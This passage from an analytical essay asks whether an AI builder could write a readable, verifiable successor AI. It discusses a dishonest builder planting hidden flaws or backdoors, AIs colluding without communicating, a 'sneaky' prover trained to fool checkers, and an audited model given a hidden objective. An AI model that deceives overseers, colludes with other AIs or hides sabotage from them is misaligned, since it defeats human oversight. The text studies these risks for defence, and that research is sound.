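Honest mistakes can outnumber sabotage. Suppose honest builders in the earlier example get one design in ten wrong, and the checks catch half of these mistakes and still catch 90% of planted flaws. Of 1,000 designs, the checks would pass 720 sound ones, 40 with honest mistakes and 20 with planted flaws. A design that passed would have a 7.7% chance of being flawed, up from 2.4%, and two-thirds of the flawed designs that passed would come from honest builders.

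More checks help only if they miss different things. Two checks that each catch 90% of flaws will together catch 99% if their failures are independent, but only 90% if they miss exactly the same flaws. Bowkis and colleagues think AI reviewers are especially likely to miss the same flaws, because many share weights, training data and training methods. They describe ten research papers that each suggest a new AI isn't scheming. If all ten depend on one theory of how AIs behave and that theory is wrong, they could all be wrong, even though together they look like strong evidence.

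Bowkis and colleagues write about safety research in general, and some of their worries apply less to a successor that comes with proofs. They class proving a mathematical result as a "crisp" task, where experts can agree on whether someone has succeeded. Deciding whether the specification covers everything that matters is a "fuzzy" task, which has no clear standard for success. A legible successor turns some of the fuzzy work into crisp work, though how much probably differs a lot between a sorting program and a general assistant.

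### Persuading people who don't trust the builder

A company may have good reasons to trust its builder that nobody else can see. After months of testing, it might put the chance of dishonesty at 1% and see no need for a rebuild, while a regulator or a rival government puts it at 50%. But if outsiders could run checks that caught 99% of flawed designs, a design that passed would lower their estimate of the risk from 50% to about 1%, and they might then allow the company to go ahead.

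Tegmark and Omohundro propose a system of this kind and compare it to drug approval, in which a company has to satisfy government-appointed experts before it can sell a new drug. Under their plan, the developer of a potentially harmful AI would have to supply a proof that it met standards that society had agreed on. Nobody would have to take the developer's word that the proof was valid. A proof checker can be very short, so two rival governments could each write their own.

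People checking a successor would still have to agree on the specification, and those who distrust a company's AI may not trust the company to define "safe". They would also need to know that the system in use is the one they checked. This is one reason Tegmark and Omohundro want tamper-proof hardware, but the people checking would then have to trust that hardware too.

Without a proof, a persuasive design could make matters worse, because a minister might be impressed by a thousand neatly labelled modules that nobody has understood as a whole. If the builder was trained to win human approval, reviewers should expect its designs to look convincing whether or not they are sound.

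### Is writing a design safer than acting?

Supporters can also reply that the builder has a much narrower job than the successor. The builder can work without internet access or money and hand over a single file, which people can study for months before running it. They might reasonably trust an AI to do the builder's job without trusting it to run a power grid.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, using the analogy of people developing a drug that increases intelligence. We don't need to be sure that they would still behave well after taking the drug if we're sure that they won't take it. Similarly, people could trust a builder at its present level of ability, under supervision, and have no idea whether a far more capable version would be safe. They would then have a use for a successor even though they trusted the builder.

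The successor is a file that will eventually act in the world. A builder that has hidden something in it can influence events through it long after the builder itself is no longer supervised.

The builder's job also requires broad knowledge. To design a system that answers medical questions, an AI probably has to know a lot about both medicine and AI design. Unlike the water company's narrow models, a builder of general-purpose systems would be among the most capable AIs in existence.

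Its owner would also be tempted to give it other work. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that AI tools without goals are not a lasting safety measure, because somebody will soon turn one into an agent by adding a simple loop, as someone could with a Scientist AI.

A company could divide the design among several AIs so that none controlled the whole. This would make sabotage harder, but Carlsmith warns that AIs might coordinate without communicating, especially if they are copies of one model. He compares this to working at a company staffed by clones of yourself, whose plans you could guess because you know how they think. Using models from different developers should reduce this risk.

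### The timing problem

A builder also has to become capable enough while people can still control it. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that this might not happen, because an AI may need to reach human level before it can write out its own knowledge, and some researchers think that is too late.

The plan therefore needs a period in which AIs can write a good successor but can't yet hide flaws from the people checking it. Nobody knows whether there will be one. Builders may get better at hiding flaws as they get better at writing successors. If that lowered the catch rate in the earlier example from 90% to 50%, the risk would rise from 2.4% to 11%, even though the builder was no more likely to be dishonest.

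Extraction might make the period start sooner, because the system that reads a network doesn't have to be that network. MIPS, the program that recovered binary addition, was far below human level. But it worked only on tiny networks, and an AI that could do the same for a frontier model might have to be very capable.

Even if the successor were perfect, the company would still have the original builder, and its competitors would have AIs of their own. Chips that ran only proved code would in principle stop unproved AIs from running, but the builder is itself an unproved network. The restriction would need an exception for it, and possibly for the training of every future builder.

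Many safety plans already depend on AIs arriving in time to help. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* calls this approach "alignment bootstrapping" and finds it in the plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic and in several independent plans. The essay questions whether companies will actually spend their resources this way. A company whose AI could do the work of thousands of researchers could use it to improve products instead, and a competitor might already be doing so. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* criticizes the plan itself, arguing that companies think alignment is too hard for them to solve, don't know how hard it is, and are relying on a method nobody has ever used. That is a strong reason not to make bootstrapping the only plan, though it doesn't show that the method would fail.

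Some evidence suggests that AIs can help before they match humans at everything. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model, including deception. For deception, the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. The agents had benchmarks to measure their progress, which a search for readable designs would still lack.

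### Carlsmith's "new paradigm"

Carlsmith considers how an AI of about human level might be used to find a more transparent way of building AI. His main concern is that people can't safely test whether a powerful AI would refuse a real chance to take over, since a failed test could be catastrophic. If they could see how the AI thinks, they would have less need for such a test. He describes three ways to get there, which are open agency, interpretability, and a "new paradigm" that would replace machine learning.

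He doesn't know what the new paradigm would be. One possibility is to make AI "good-old-fashioned again", by which he means writing it directly as software. Programmers who write a system themselves understand its mechanism from the start, so they don't have to reverse-engineer it.

The obvious objection is that machine learning works far better than any known alternative. Carlsmith expects it to play a central part in building human-level AI if that arrives fairly soon. But he points out that people could switch to a more transparent method later. They could first use machine learning to build AIs of roughly human level, then have those AIs look for such a method, and adopt it before anyone builds a superintelligence.

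This gives supporters a better answer to the timing problem, since the builder can be at human level as long as the successor is built before much more powerful AI arrives. But the dilemma remains. Carlsmith says that any method that relies on AI labour has to either avoid AIs that work against it or get safe and useful work out of them anyway.

He also calls the idea itself "by far the most speculative approach to transparency" and says that it is mostly a hope, with little guidance on how to make AI safer in the near term. A new paradigm could bring its own risks. It might not even be transparent, because a superintelligence built by any method could think in concepts that people cannot understand.

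Another weakness of the comparison with old-fashioned software is that an AI would write the code under this plan, so people would have to understand it by reading it. Carlsmith expects that AIs will at some point write code that humans basically can't evaluate directly.

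## Can a readable system do what a trained network does?

The old-fashioned software Carlsmith imagines would have to work about as well as the networks it replaced. Tegmark and Omohundro think it could, because they believe people need a network only to discover an algorithm. The people who proposed constructability are less sure, and say their plan depends on whether plain code, perhaps with a few small networks in it, could ever beat GPT-2 or AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Critics of the plan suspect that broad ability consists of a huge number of small learned adjustments with no shorter description.

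### What could be written down

Some of what networks learn is compact. The addition method that researchers recovered from a recurrent network fits into eight rows and works for numbers of any length. No formula will produce facts like the entries in a phone directory, but a directory doesn't need to be short, because people can check any entry without reading the rest.

Judgement is harder because it can depend on many weak cues that change one another's meaning, as when deciding whether a photograph shows a dog. Suppose a judgement depends on 20 yes-or-no cues. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations of cues, and a rule must give a yes or no for each, so there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ possible rules. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ programs are shorter than a million bits, so almost none of these rules has a program that short.

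Real judgements aren't random picks from that list. A network that does well on new photographs must have learned some pattern from the ones it was trained on. But that pattern might take a thousand lines to write down or a billion, and we can't tell which from the counting argument.

Many jobs require all three kinds of knowledge. A doctor looks up which drugs interact, calculates a dose and judges whether a patient seems seriously ill. A successor might use a database for the interactions and ordinary code for the dose, but still need a network to judge how ill the patient seems.

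### Stockfish

Chess provides the longest record of readable code competing with trained networks. Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers have developed since 2008. It looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move with the best result against strong replies. Until 2020, the developers wrote the scoring formula by hand, combining chess concepts such as attacks on the king, and tuned it by running test games.

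Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 250 gives 81%.

The people who proposed constructability cite Stockfish as evidence that readable code can improve without growing. By their count, its code stayed at about 14,000 lines from version 1 to version 10, while its rating on one list rose from 2748 to 3528. That difference implies that version 10 would score about 99% against version 1. Developers tested proposed changes by having the new and old versions play each other. The Stockfish project reported that its testing system peaked at 17,466 processor cores playing 25,600 games a minute.

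Stockfish 11 was the chess engine's last release with only the hand-written formula. Its developers estimated that on an ordinary four-core processor it could match the human champion with a thousandth of the thinking time. A few months before the release, Stockfish beat a descendant of Leela, a neural-network engine, to win a major computer tournament.

On 6 August 2020, the developers of the chess engine Stockfish added a small neural network that scores a position from basic inputs, such as where the pieces are. In the first of two tests reported in *introducing nnue evaluation*, the version with the network won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264 against the version with the hand-written evaluation, a lead of about 93 Elo. The network had trained on millions of positions already scored by a search several moves deep, so it learned to estimate the result of a search without running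 one. Programmers could fit a readable formula to the same data, but the formula could use only the concepts they had thought of.

The old formula remained for three years as a faster option for lopsided positions. This arrangement added 20 Elo in 2020, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki. By the summer of 2023 the formula added only about 2 Elo, and the developers deleted it. In their explanation, reproduced in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, they said the formula was probably the best of its kind but took up roughly a quarter of the code. They had also hoped to get ideas from it for new network inputs, but they hadn't. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without the formula, used a second, smaller network for lopsided positions, so a network now did even the work for which the readable formula had been kept because it was faster.

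By then the formula was about 250 Elo weaker than the network, according to *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of Stockfish's documentation. That comparison is unfair because the developers had frozen the formula in 2020 but kept improving the network. The network's lead of about 90 Elo on the day of the switch is a better guide. It is still a bad result for readable code, since developers had worked on the formula for more than a decade and the network was new to the project.

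Supporters can fairly say that volunteers, without help from AI, wrote plain code that became far stronger than any human at chess. Critics can answer that chess suits readable code unusually well, because its rules are exact and a computer can measure any improvement by playing thousands of games. If a network easily beat readable code at chess, readable code should do worse at tasks with vaguer aims. But nobody kept working on the formula, so we don't know how much closer it could have come to the network's strength.

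The present engine combines a trained network with a search that people still write. The search includes rules that, according to Stockfish, make it ignore more than 90% of moves. These rules may have kept improving after 2020. In *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a forum thread, one user reported that version 16 with its network removed was 30 to 40 Elo stronger than the last version before the network. The evaluation formula was frozen, so the gain presumably came from the search, though this was one person's test, using fast games. Version 18 also brings back human concepts in another form, by giving the network information about threats as an input.

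### Programs that language models discover

AI systems can now do some of the work that Stockfish's volunteers did. In 2023, Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, which uses a language model to write small functions for mathematical problems. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite whole codebases. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve made measurable improvements on long-standing problems, including matrix multiplication.

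AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs and their scores. It shows some of them to a language model, which proposes changes, then runs and scores each new program. The best ones become the starting point for the next round. The model's weights don't change. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) points out that the scores come from running the programs, not from anyone's opinion of them, so the search can run for a long time without the model's false claims misleading it.

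*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies this kind of search to the puzzle of fitting as many 1s as possible into a grid of 0s and 1s without creating a forbidden block of 1s. If no four 1s may lie at the corners of a rectangle, a three-by-three grid can hold at most six. A computer can check any proposed grid by trying every rectangle.

The method has also become cheap. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports breaking ten records on Packomania, a public list of the best circle packings found so far, for $28. The system is a single Python script that calls a language model once per round.

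These are real discoveries in ordinary code, but they all solve compact problems, where a short program can check an answer exactly. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) states that this kind of search requires, in general, an evaluator that gives every program a numerical score. Language modelling meets this requirement too, because a program can be scored on how well it predicts the next word. So people could run the same search for a readable language model, but the best program might be enormous.

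A search for higher scores can also make programs harder to read. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. An early version added one step to a simple design, while the final program had complicated gating and regularization. The gains on test data were also smaller than the researchers had expected from the search.

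### Turning transformers into programs

Other researchers start with a transformer and try to recover a program from it. One way is to restrict the network so that it can be converted into code after training. In a *Transformer Program*, each part of the network starts with a mixture of several variables, and training gradually forces it to use only one. A script then translates these choices into Python. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) tests the original network, the version with fixed choices and the Python separately, because the three may give different answers.

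*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design that did about as well as MIPS on the tasks the two had in common. It also handled tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS could not.

These methods need a specially built network, but Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked with small, ordinarily trained transformers with one to four layers. RASP is a programming language whose operations match those of a transformer, such as picking out earlier positions and averaging what is stored there. Huang and colleagues proved that, under one simplifying assumption, they could translate such a network exactly into a version of RASP.

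The exact translation can be very long because it needs a separate variable for every route through the network. For a four-layer network that finds the most common letter in a string, it had 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues reduced it to three lines by removing whatever had little effect on the output. The shorter program calculates each letter's share of the string and picks the letter with the largest share. Given "abbab", it calculates 0.4 for a and 0.6 for b, and answers b.

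The method usually worked on networks that had learned a general rule. The networks trained on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and were tested on inputs of up to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, some networks could handle the longer inputs, and the method found a short program for each task. It also did so for 9 of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules) where some networks passed the same test. It failed on the three tasks and three languages where no network could handle the longer inputs. Those networks may have relied on many separate shortcuts that no short program could reproduce.

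Huang and colleagues counted a program as faithful if it matched the network's output on at least 90% of inputs. That threshold is far too low for a replacement, which could disagree with the network on one loan application in ten. The researchers think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program because its training data vary so much, though it may contain readable sub-programs for particular tasks.

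Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, looked for such pieces in real language models, including GPT-2 and two larger models with about 1 billion and 3 billion weights. They studied *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier words it draws on. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of what each head attended to, and it wrote Python to reproduce the pattern. This cost about $150 for 1,664 heads.

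A program's score measures how closely its attention weights match the head's. It is the sum of the smaller of the two weights for every pair of words, divided by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose a head gives 0.7 of its attention to one word and 0.3 to another, and the program gives 0.5 to each. The smaller weights add up to 0.8 and the larger ones to 1.2, so the score is 67%. The best programs imitated larger models more closely, averaging 69% on GPT-2, 74% on the 1-billion-parameter model and 79% on the 3-billion-parameter one.

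Hayes and colleagues then replaced the heads' patterns in the networks with the programs, starting with the best matches. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16%. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so a 16% rise is like choosing among between 11 and 12 equally likely words instead of 10. But many of the heads that were easiest to match hardly mattered. In the 1-billion-parameter model, deleting heads did no more harm than replacing them until about a quarter of the heads were gone. After that, replacing them did less harm, which suggests that the programs had captured something useful.

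Most of the network also stayed unchanged. The programs calculate which words an attention head attends to, but not how the head uses those words. In GPT-2, the weights that determine what all the heads attend to make up about 11% of the total, so replacing the attention patterns in a quarter of the heads removes about 3% of the network. Nobody can compare these programs with a known correct answer, either. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) write in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that they know of no established way to find a provably correct circuit in a real-world transformer.

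### Cyc and the bitter lesson

People have already tried to write down general knowledge by hand. In 1984, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to encode common sense as logical statements such as "a person can't be in two places at once". He hoped Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. After nearly four decades it held tens of millions of statements and had some commercial customers, but it never reached the general ability that language models got from training on text.

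An AI builder would remove one of Cyc's problems, the slowness of human authors. It wouldn't necessarily remove the problem of exceptions, because writing statements faster also produces conflicts between them faster. "Birds fly", for example, needs exceptions for penguins, chicks and birds with broken wings, and then a rule for deciding which statement applies when two conflict.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems and keep losing to general methods that use more computing power. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Stockfish's switch to a network in 2020 fits this pattern.

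Proponents of constructability reply that Sutton's lesson favours computation and search, and doesn't require deep learning. They want AIs to write and test huge numbers of code changes, which would also make use of more computing power. This is a good answer to the charge that they are repeating Cyc. Sutton's argument doesn't imply that a general method must produce something unreadable, and AlphaEvolve is a general method that produces code.

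But Sutton named two methods that keep improving with more computing power, search and learning, and the reply covers only one. He also thought the contents of minds are irredeemably complex. If he is right, a search for readable code could find a program that scores well but is too complicated for anyone to follow.

### Would a person's concepts fit into 100 million lines?

The constructability proposal includes a rough estimate of how large a plainly coded mind would be. If someone learns one new concept a minute for 20 years, that makes about 10 million concepts. At ten lines each, they would take 100 million lines of code, about the size the proposal gives for Apple's macOS.

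The arithmetic is right (20 × 365 × 24 × 60 = 10,512,000), but the calculation assumes that the person learns day and night. With eight hours of sleep, the total falls to about 7 million. One concept a minute also seems fast for concepts that people would notice themselves learning.

The figure of ten lines is much less certain. Ten lines might be enough for "a bachelor is an unmarried man", but nobody has written a ten-line program that recognises a dog in a photograph. Even the flower recogniser relied on trained networks to detect petals and disks. If the average concept took 1,000 lines, the total would be 10 billion lines. The estimate also leaves out abilities people are born with, such as seeing edges and faces, which a program would need too.

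The estimate also assumes that concepts can be written separately. Ten million concepts form about 50 trillion pairs. If one pair in a million needed ten lines of its own, as "bird" and "broken wing" might, that would add 500 million lines, five times the original estimate. If one pair in 10,000 did, it would add 50 billion. The real number is unknown, and it might be far smaller because good general rules could cover many pairs at once.

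At 40 characters a line, the estimated 100 million lines would take up about 4 gigabytes, as much as a network of 2 billion weights at two bytes each. Networks of that size can hold a conversation, although they know much less than the largest models. Readable general AI therefore seems conceivable, but the estimate gives little reason to expect it.

### What happens if the readable system is worse

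A readable system might work well and still be replaced by an opaque one. Stockfish could beat any human with its old evaluation formula, and some users in the forum thread objected to replacing it with a black box. But the developers were competing to build the strongest engine, and the formula no longer added enough strength to justify keeping it.

If a readable system performs worse than a trained network, how much that matters depends on the job. In chess, trading or cyberattack, a system has to beat its rivals, so a small disadvantage can make it useless. A payroll program only has to be correct, so once a readable version is good enough, the employer gains little from a more capable network, and the readable version may be cheaper to run. Readable successors could therefore spread through much of the economy while companies kept opaque networks for their most competitive work, which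 may also be the most dangerous.

A developer can also gain from taking a risk that mostly falls on other people. Suppose an opaque system would earn a company $100 million a year more than a readable one, but has a 1% yearly chance of an accident that costs $20 billion. If the company could pay at most $5 billion before going bankrupt, its expected loss would be $50 million, and it would come out $50 million ahead by choosing the opaque system. Society's expected loss would be $200 million, twice the company's extra earnings. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

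A law requiring readable systems for certain uses would remove the disadvantage among companies that had to obey it. They could still lose business to foreign competitors, and obeying might be expensive. If a readable network needed at least 100 times as much computing, as OpenAI's sparse models did, few governments would want to impose such a law on their own industry. The researchers who proposed constructability think AI companies would have to agree not to deploy their powerful opaque models directly, and they admit that such an agreement looks very unstable.

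### Tests that would narrow the disagreement

This would be easiest to test in chess. Researchers could remove Stockfish's network and have a current AI write a readable formula to replace it, using the existing testing system to score each attempt. They would have to limit both the length of the code and the number of constants in it, or the AI could copy a network into a table. If a few thousand lines recovered most of the 250 Elo, that would suggest the old formula lost more because people had put too little work into it than because readable code can't do the job.

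A test with text would be more informative. TinyStories is a collection of simple stories used to train very small language models. A builder could try to write a program, with no trained network in it, that predicts the next word in new stories as well as one of these models does. The baseline would be a table of common word sequences, which can be made without understanding the stories. Researchers could then ask for a change to the program that guarantees something about the stories it writes, such as that parents never abandon their children. This would show whether being able to read the code gives people any control over the program's output.

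How fast the code grows as models get larger is also important. Suppose the program needs 10,000 lines to match a model with a million weights. Matching a model with a trillion weights would take 10 billion lines if the code grew in proportion to the number of weights, but only 10 million if it grew with the square root. Results for three or four small models would start to show which is closer, although the pattern might not continue to the largest models.

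A success would be stronger evidence than a failure. One readable program that matched a small language model would refute the claim that language needs a neural network. If the attempt failed, the builder might not have been good enough, and researchers would have to repeat it with better builders. The case against readable systems would become much stronger if several generations of builders improved at everything else and the gap between their readable programs and trained networks stayed the same.

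## Could the builder hide flaws in a readable design?

Even if a builder wrote a readable program that worked as well as a trained network, people could read every line and still miss its flaws. Any builder can make mistakes, but a dishonest one can also add a *planted flaw*, a deliberate defect, and choose where to put it.

Ordinary testing is much less useful when the builder may have planted a flaw deliberately. Suppose a flaw affects one possible loan application in a trillion. If the flaw is an accident, a bank that handles a million applications a year has about a one-in-a-million chance of meeting it each year, and can reasonably ignore it. If the builder planted it, someone may know which application triggers it and can submit that one. A million random tests would almost certainly miss the flaw in either case.

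A planted flaw can also look like an honest mistake. Suppose the bank's rule should cover anyone who has held a job for five years or more, but the program only covers people with more than five. Testing the program on applicants with four, five and six years would reveal the error, and the bank should correct it whatever the cause. But if honest builders make this mistake as often as dishonest ones plant it, finding it doesn't help the bank decide which kind of builder it has.

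Some flaws are in the numbers a program uses rather than its logic. The bank's program might adjust each score using a table of 40,000 postcodes. One line of code looks up the adjustment, and a reviewer can confirm in seconds that the line is correct, but that check would not reveal an error in row 31,207 of the table. To find the error, the bank could recalculate the table from its own repayment records and compare the two.

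Modules that are sound by themselves can also cause harm together, as the water company's did. If one module reported demand in litres per hour and another expected litres per half-hour, the company would pump twice as much water as it needed. Tests of the whole system would catch this, and so would a rule that every number passed between modules must carry its unit. (Reading the code can't reveal a flaw that a compiler adds afterwards, or show that the specification forgot to forbid something.)

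### The Underhanded C Contest

Programmers have competed at hiding flaws in readable code. The Underhanded C Contest asked for programs in C, a widely used programming language, that looked clear and innocent but secretly misbehaved. Each year's task was a simple data-processing problem, and the main goal was to get the code past programmers who read it. Entrants wrote programs that miscount votes or take small amounts of money from financial transactions. In 2008, the task was to black out parts of an image while leaving a faint trace of what had been there. The judges gave extra points if the error, once found, looked like an innocent bug.

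The 2015 contest comes closest to the problem of a dishonest builder. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, sponsored a task based on arms control, where one country's inspectors may have to rely on software that another country could have tampered with. The organisation's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* explains that such a program could convince an inspector that a fake warhead was real, letting a state take credit for disarming without doing so. The judges looked for brevity, readability and plausible deniability. Scott Craver, who founded the contest, described Linus Åkesson's winning program as "completely innocent, simple, short and readable". The organisation added that there was no consensus on how best to develop trusted software.

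The contest proves that a short, clear program can contain a flaw that is hard to see, but it doesn't measure how often a careful reviewer would miss one. The winner was the best of more than 40 entries that year (Craver, *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, 2016). C also allows many risky operations that stricter languages forbid.

### What code reviewers miss

Two experiments led by Larissa Braz at the University of Zurich measured how many security flaws reviewers find. For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. One version had the textbook flaw of copying a user's input straight into a database command. The other accepted a negative quantity that would benefit the user. The researchers didn't mention security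 until after the first review.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people a 160-line code change with two flaws. The program could write a user's password into an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method. The researchers asked 117 participants to focus on security and gave the other 33 no special instructions.

| Flaw | Type of review | Reviewers who found it |
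|---|---|---|
| User's input copied into a database command | Ordinary | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| Negative quantity accepted | Ordinary | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Password written to an error log | Ordinary | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| Password written to an error log | Security | 54 of 117 (46%) |
| Outdated password protection | Ordinary | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Outdated password protection | Security | 73 of 117 (62%) |

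Whether reviewers found a flaw depended heavily on what they were looking for. Only one person found the password in the log during an ordinary review, and that person worked at a bank that warns its staff about this problem. Many who missed a flaw said they had been concentrating on other things, such as the structure of the code.

But reviewers often missed the vulnerability even when they were looking for it. In the 2021 experiment, the researchers told people that the code contained a vulnerability and let the 80 who had missed it look again. Only 20 then found it. More than two-thirds of the reviewers whose code had the negative-quantity flaw never found it, and eight of them said they had mistaken an unrelated bug for the vulnerability. A reviewer who has found one problem should therefore keep looking.

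In the 2022 experiment, 76 of the reviewers also received a security checklist with questions that pointed to the two flaws, but it did not significantly improve their results. Expertise may matter more, since two professional security engineers who tried the task beforehand each found both flaws.

The reviewers were volunteers reading unfamiliar code online, and a paid team with weeks to spend would probably do better. But the changes were very short, and the flaws were common kinds that security guides describe. A builder's design might have a million lines, and its flaws might not resemble anything in a guide.

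### When people can see the model's formula

In these experiments everybody could read the code, so the results don't show whether being able to read a system helps people notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple model. Some could see its formula as well as its predictions, and others saw only the predictions, which were the same for everyone.

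The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, which worked well for ordinary apartments. The researchers showed participants a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price, and anyone who saw the formula could have worked out why the prediction was far too high. But people who saw the formula corrected the mistake less than people who didn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices a tenth as high.

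In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimate for every apartment before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It came back in the fourth, except among people warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula overwhelmed people and distracted them from the apartment.

This is good evidence that showing people how a system works doesn't automatically help them catch its errors. It is weaker evidence about auditors, because the participants were members of the public trying to guess prices. The formula did help the researchers, who read it, saw that it gave too much weight to bathrooms, and chose the unusual apartments to exploit this weakness. A verifier could likewise use the design to look for cases where the system would fail. Reviewers could also write down the right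 answer for each case before they see the system's answer.

Readable programs can also be easier to repair. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had an AI write short programs that steer a character around a grid. People with a basic understanding of programming then edited the programs for three tasks on which the AI had done poorly. Three edits raised the average reward by 97.1%, and five raised it by 125%. The experiment was small, with three people thanked in the paper for taking part, and nobody had hidden anything in the programs. The participants also knew the programs needed improving, whereas a flawed successor might seem to work perfectly to a reviewer.

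### Training an AI to be easy to check

An AI can learn to present its work more clearly, and OpenAI tested whether this helps people judge the work correctly. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two language models from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems. The larger model, the *prover*, wrote solutions, and the smaller one estimated how likely each solution was to be correct.

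The prover earned a reward for correct solutions in its "helpful" role and for wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. In both roles, the reward was bigger if the smaller model found the solution convincing. A solution that fitted the role always earned more than one that didn't, so the sneaky prover couldn't do well by giving convincing correct answers. After each round, the smaller model trained on solutions from the earlier rounds and learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The prover then trained against the improved checker.

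The researchers wanted two properties. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the checker accepts them. *Soundness* means that the checker rejects every wrong solution, even one written to fool it. In later rounds, the checker grew harder to fool and the helpful prover solved more problems, though neither model became perfect.

The researchers also asked people to judge the solutions under a time limit. As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Wrong solutions that fooled the small model also tended to fool people.

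Training against a small AI checker can make an honest builder's work easier for humans to check. But it's risky if the builder may be dishonest, because practice against a checker can also make an AI better at producing misleading work.

Training the prover to be clear also made it less accurate, a loss the paper calls a "legibility tax". A prover trained only to get the right answer solved more problems, but people found its solutions hard to evaluate.

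The method relied on an answer key, but nobody has a list of all the flaws in a successor that runs a hospital's records. A company could plant some flaws itself and train a checker to find them. Kirchner and colleagues also defined soundness only against provers of the same kind as the helpful one, so a much more capable builder might still fool a checker that met this standard.

### Audits for planted objectives

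A dishonest builder might want to give the successor a hidden goal, which would affect its behaviour in many situations. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors could find such a goal. It trained a language model to do whatever the model believed the automatic scoring system used in training would reward, even if users wouldn't want it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and didn't find it.

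This was one goal in one model, and the training data contained documents about the scoring system's quirks, which gave the successful teams something to search for. Still, the result supports giving auditors as much access as possible. A successor written in plain code would be easier to inspect than a set of weights, but it might come with no training data, and the reasons for each line would be in the builder's network, which nobody can read. A company could partly make up for this by keeping every draft, test result and message that the builder produced and giving them to the auditors.

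### A game between an attacker and a defender

Computer scientists have also studied mathematically when a defender can catch a planted flaw. They call the flaw a *backdoor* if it makes a system behave differently on a secret input, the *trigger*. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) cite a 2022 proof that some learned models can have backdoors that no practical test can detect, even with full access to the model. They therefore give the defender the easier task of deciding whether one particular input is a trigger, rather than whether the whole model is free of backdoors.

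They describe this as a game about a class of functions, which here means all the systems a builder is allowed to deliver. Each function answers yes or no to every input.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function f from the class and decides how common each input is.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from those inputs.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
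4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and has to decide which it has. It can examine the whole function and try it on other random inputs.

A simple class helps the defender. Suppose the bank allows only rules of the form "lend to everyone who scores at least t", and scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The original rule has t = 50, and ε is one in 1,000. If the trigger is an applicant who scores 80, the attacker can get that person refused only by raising t above 80. This would also refuse everyone between 50 and 80, which is 30% of applicants and far more than ε allows. The attacker can move t by at most 0.1 points, so it can succeed only if the trigger scores between about 49.9 and 50.1, which has a 0.2% chance of happening.

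Now suppose the bank allows any table that lists 1,000 applicants with a separate yes or no for each. The attacker fills in the original table by tossing coins, then changes one entry. One change in 1,000 is within the limit. The changed table looks just as random as the original, so the defender can only guess. The table is readable, but the other 999 entries don't help anyone work out what the changed one should be.

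The *VC dimension* measures this difference between the two classes. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of answers. For the table it is 1,000. For the threshold rules it is 1, because if two applicants score 40 and 60, no threshold accepts the first and refuses the second. Christiano and colleagues proved that if the defender has unlimited computing power, the highest probability of winning that it can guarantee is

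max(½, 1 − Θ(VC dimension × ε)),

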